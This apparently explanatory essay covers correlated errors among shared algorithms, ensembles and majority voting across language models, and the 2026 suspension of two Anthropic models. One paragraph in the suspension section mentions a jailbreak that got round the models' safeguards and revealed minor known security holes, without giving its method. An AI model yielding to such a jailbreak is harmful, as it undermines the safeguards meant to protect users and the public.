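A shared algorithm can also drop a good option too early. A website that always recommends whatever has done best so far may drop a good product after a few unlucky results, and then never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Suppose this happens to 10 per cent of good products. If everyone uses one website, those products are lost, but three websites with separate records would all drop the same good product only 0.1 per cent of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this for a choice between two options. Over a long enough period, people who share all their records are more likely to end up wrong about which option is better. They add that companies such as Google and Netflix reduce the problem by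 deliberately showing some less promising results.

Researchers have proposed an ensemble, a single system that combines the estimates of many algorithms. In their simulation of hiring, the true values of 1,000 candidates had a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in each firm's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5. An ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best candidates, separate algorithms did almost as well, and one ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

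Averaging works well in this simulation because the errors are independent. With 25 firms, the standard deviation of the average error is only 0.1. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation could never fall below about 0.27, however many firms joined. Adding models eventually stops helping in the *k*-model formula for the same reason. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that independent errors are unrealistic. They are also unsure whether ensembles are practical, because somebody would have to build and pay for every system.

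Even a very good ensemble would be a monoculture if everyone used it. It should make fewer mistakes than the individual models in it, but each remaining mistake would affect all its users. An ensemble therefore addresses the objection about lost information better than the worry about many applications failing on the same day.

### How voting does in practice

Several studies in 2026 tested majority voting, the simplest way to combine language models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often missed the correct answer because models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, on average 87 per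 cent of the time.

Gemini's score is a demanding comparison, because a lawyer would have to know in advance which model was best. The average model scored only 0.75, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Voting therefore protected users against choosing a poor model, but choosing a good one would have worked better. The weaker models' votes counted as much as the stronger models' votes, so a vote among the best four might have done better.

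Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* voters have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about as much as

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent voters. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6.

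| Test | Panel of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli estimates that nine models with the same individual error rates, but independent errors, would have scored about 94 per cent on MNLI by voting. Giving better models more weight, or combining the votes in other established ways, recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall. Even when all nine models agreed on the answer to an MNLI question, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

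Kohli attributes only a small part of the shortfall to difficult questions, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. A question can be easy for people and hard for every language model, so this result does not settle the dispute over whether shared difficulty explains shared errors.

A group of closely related models can also outvote a better one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes this in a set of 17 models that answer questions about pictures, five of them from the same family. A weighted vote scored 86.7 per cent overall, against 86.3 for the best model. But on one set of questions, 2.5 per cent of the total, the best model scored 79 per cent and the vote got every question wrong.

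When every model answers a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls the share of such questions β. The highest accuracy any such method can reach is therefore 1 − β. Error correlations between pairs of models are not enough to calculate β. The table shows two groups of three models answering four questions.

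| Question | Models that are wrong in group A | Models that are wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and any two models are both wrong on one, so the error correlations are all zero. But someone who always knew which model to believe could answer every question correctly with group A and only three with group B.

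Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2 per cent. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2 per cent. A company that checks its suppliers two at a time may therefore underestimate how often all of them will fail on the same task.

Most attempts to combine models fall well short of the best possible score. In a smaller test with 15 models, the best one scored 92.3 per cent on a mixture of questions, and picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 96.7 per cent. Chen trained a program to send each question to the most suitable model, but it gained less than a tenth of that difference, which could be chance. When Chen asked a language model to do the same job, it sent every question to the model that was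 best overall. Variety did help when the combined models were about equally good, so a second model is most useful if it is nearly as accurate as the first and fails on different questions.

### When a model disappears

A second model can also serve as a replacement. Anthropic's customers needed one on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July (Moon, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

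The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said it had seen the method reveal only a few minor, known security holes, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic, two governments' testers and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Concentrating that much testing on one model made it harder to misuse, but its users still lost access to it within an evening.

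This was probably an easy case for most customers. The models had been available for only three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so few businesses could have come to depend on them. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a company that had just moved to Fable could return to the model it had used the week before, with its existing prompts and tests. There is little public evidence of how customers coped.

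Losing a model after two years of use would be harder. A developer can often change the model behind an application by editing one line of its settings, but prompts that suit one model may work badly with another, and any fine-tuning has to be repeated on the new model. The developer also has to test the application again, and a hospital may not be allowed to skip that step. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, customers would have needed another supplier that evening.

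If one supplier's model becomes unavailable, other suppliers might not have room for its customers. Suppose one company serves 40 per cent of the market and its rivals serve the other 60, using 90 per cent of their computing capacity. The rivals could take on only about a sixth of the first company's customers. A company that plans to switch suppliers in an emergency should reserve capacity or keep a smaller model that it can run itself. Having a different supplier protects a company well against a government order aimed at one supplier, but less well if the government's worry applies to every model of similar ability.

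Keeping a tested spare is a compromise between the two arrangements in the testing example. Suppose a company devotes three of its four units of testing to its usual model and one to a replacement from another supplier. The main model then has a 1.25 per cent chance of a serious flaw, twice as high as if it had received all the testing, and the replacement has a 5 per cent chance. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.06 per cent, a tenth of the risk with a single model. If the replacement has a one-in-four chance of being flawed when the main model is, the chance that both are flawed rises to 0.3 per cent, half the risk with a single model.

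A backup model is useful only if somebody notices that the main model has failed. Anthropic's customers knew immediately that Fable was unavailable, but a clinic may not notice that its transcription software occasionally invents a sentence, and so may see no reason to switch even if it has an excellent replacement ready.
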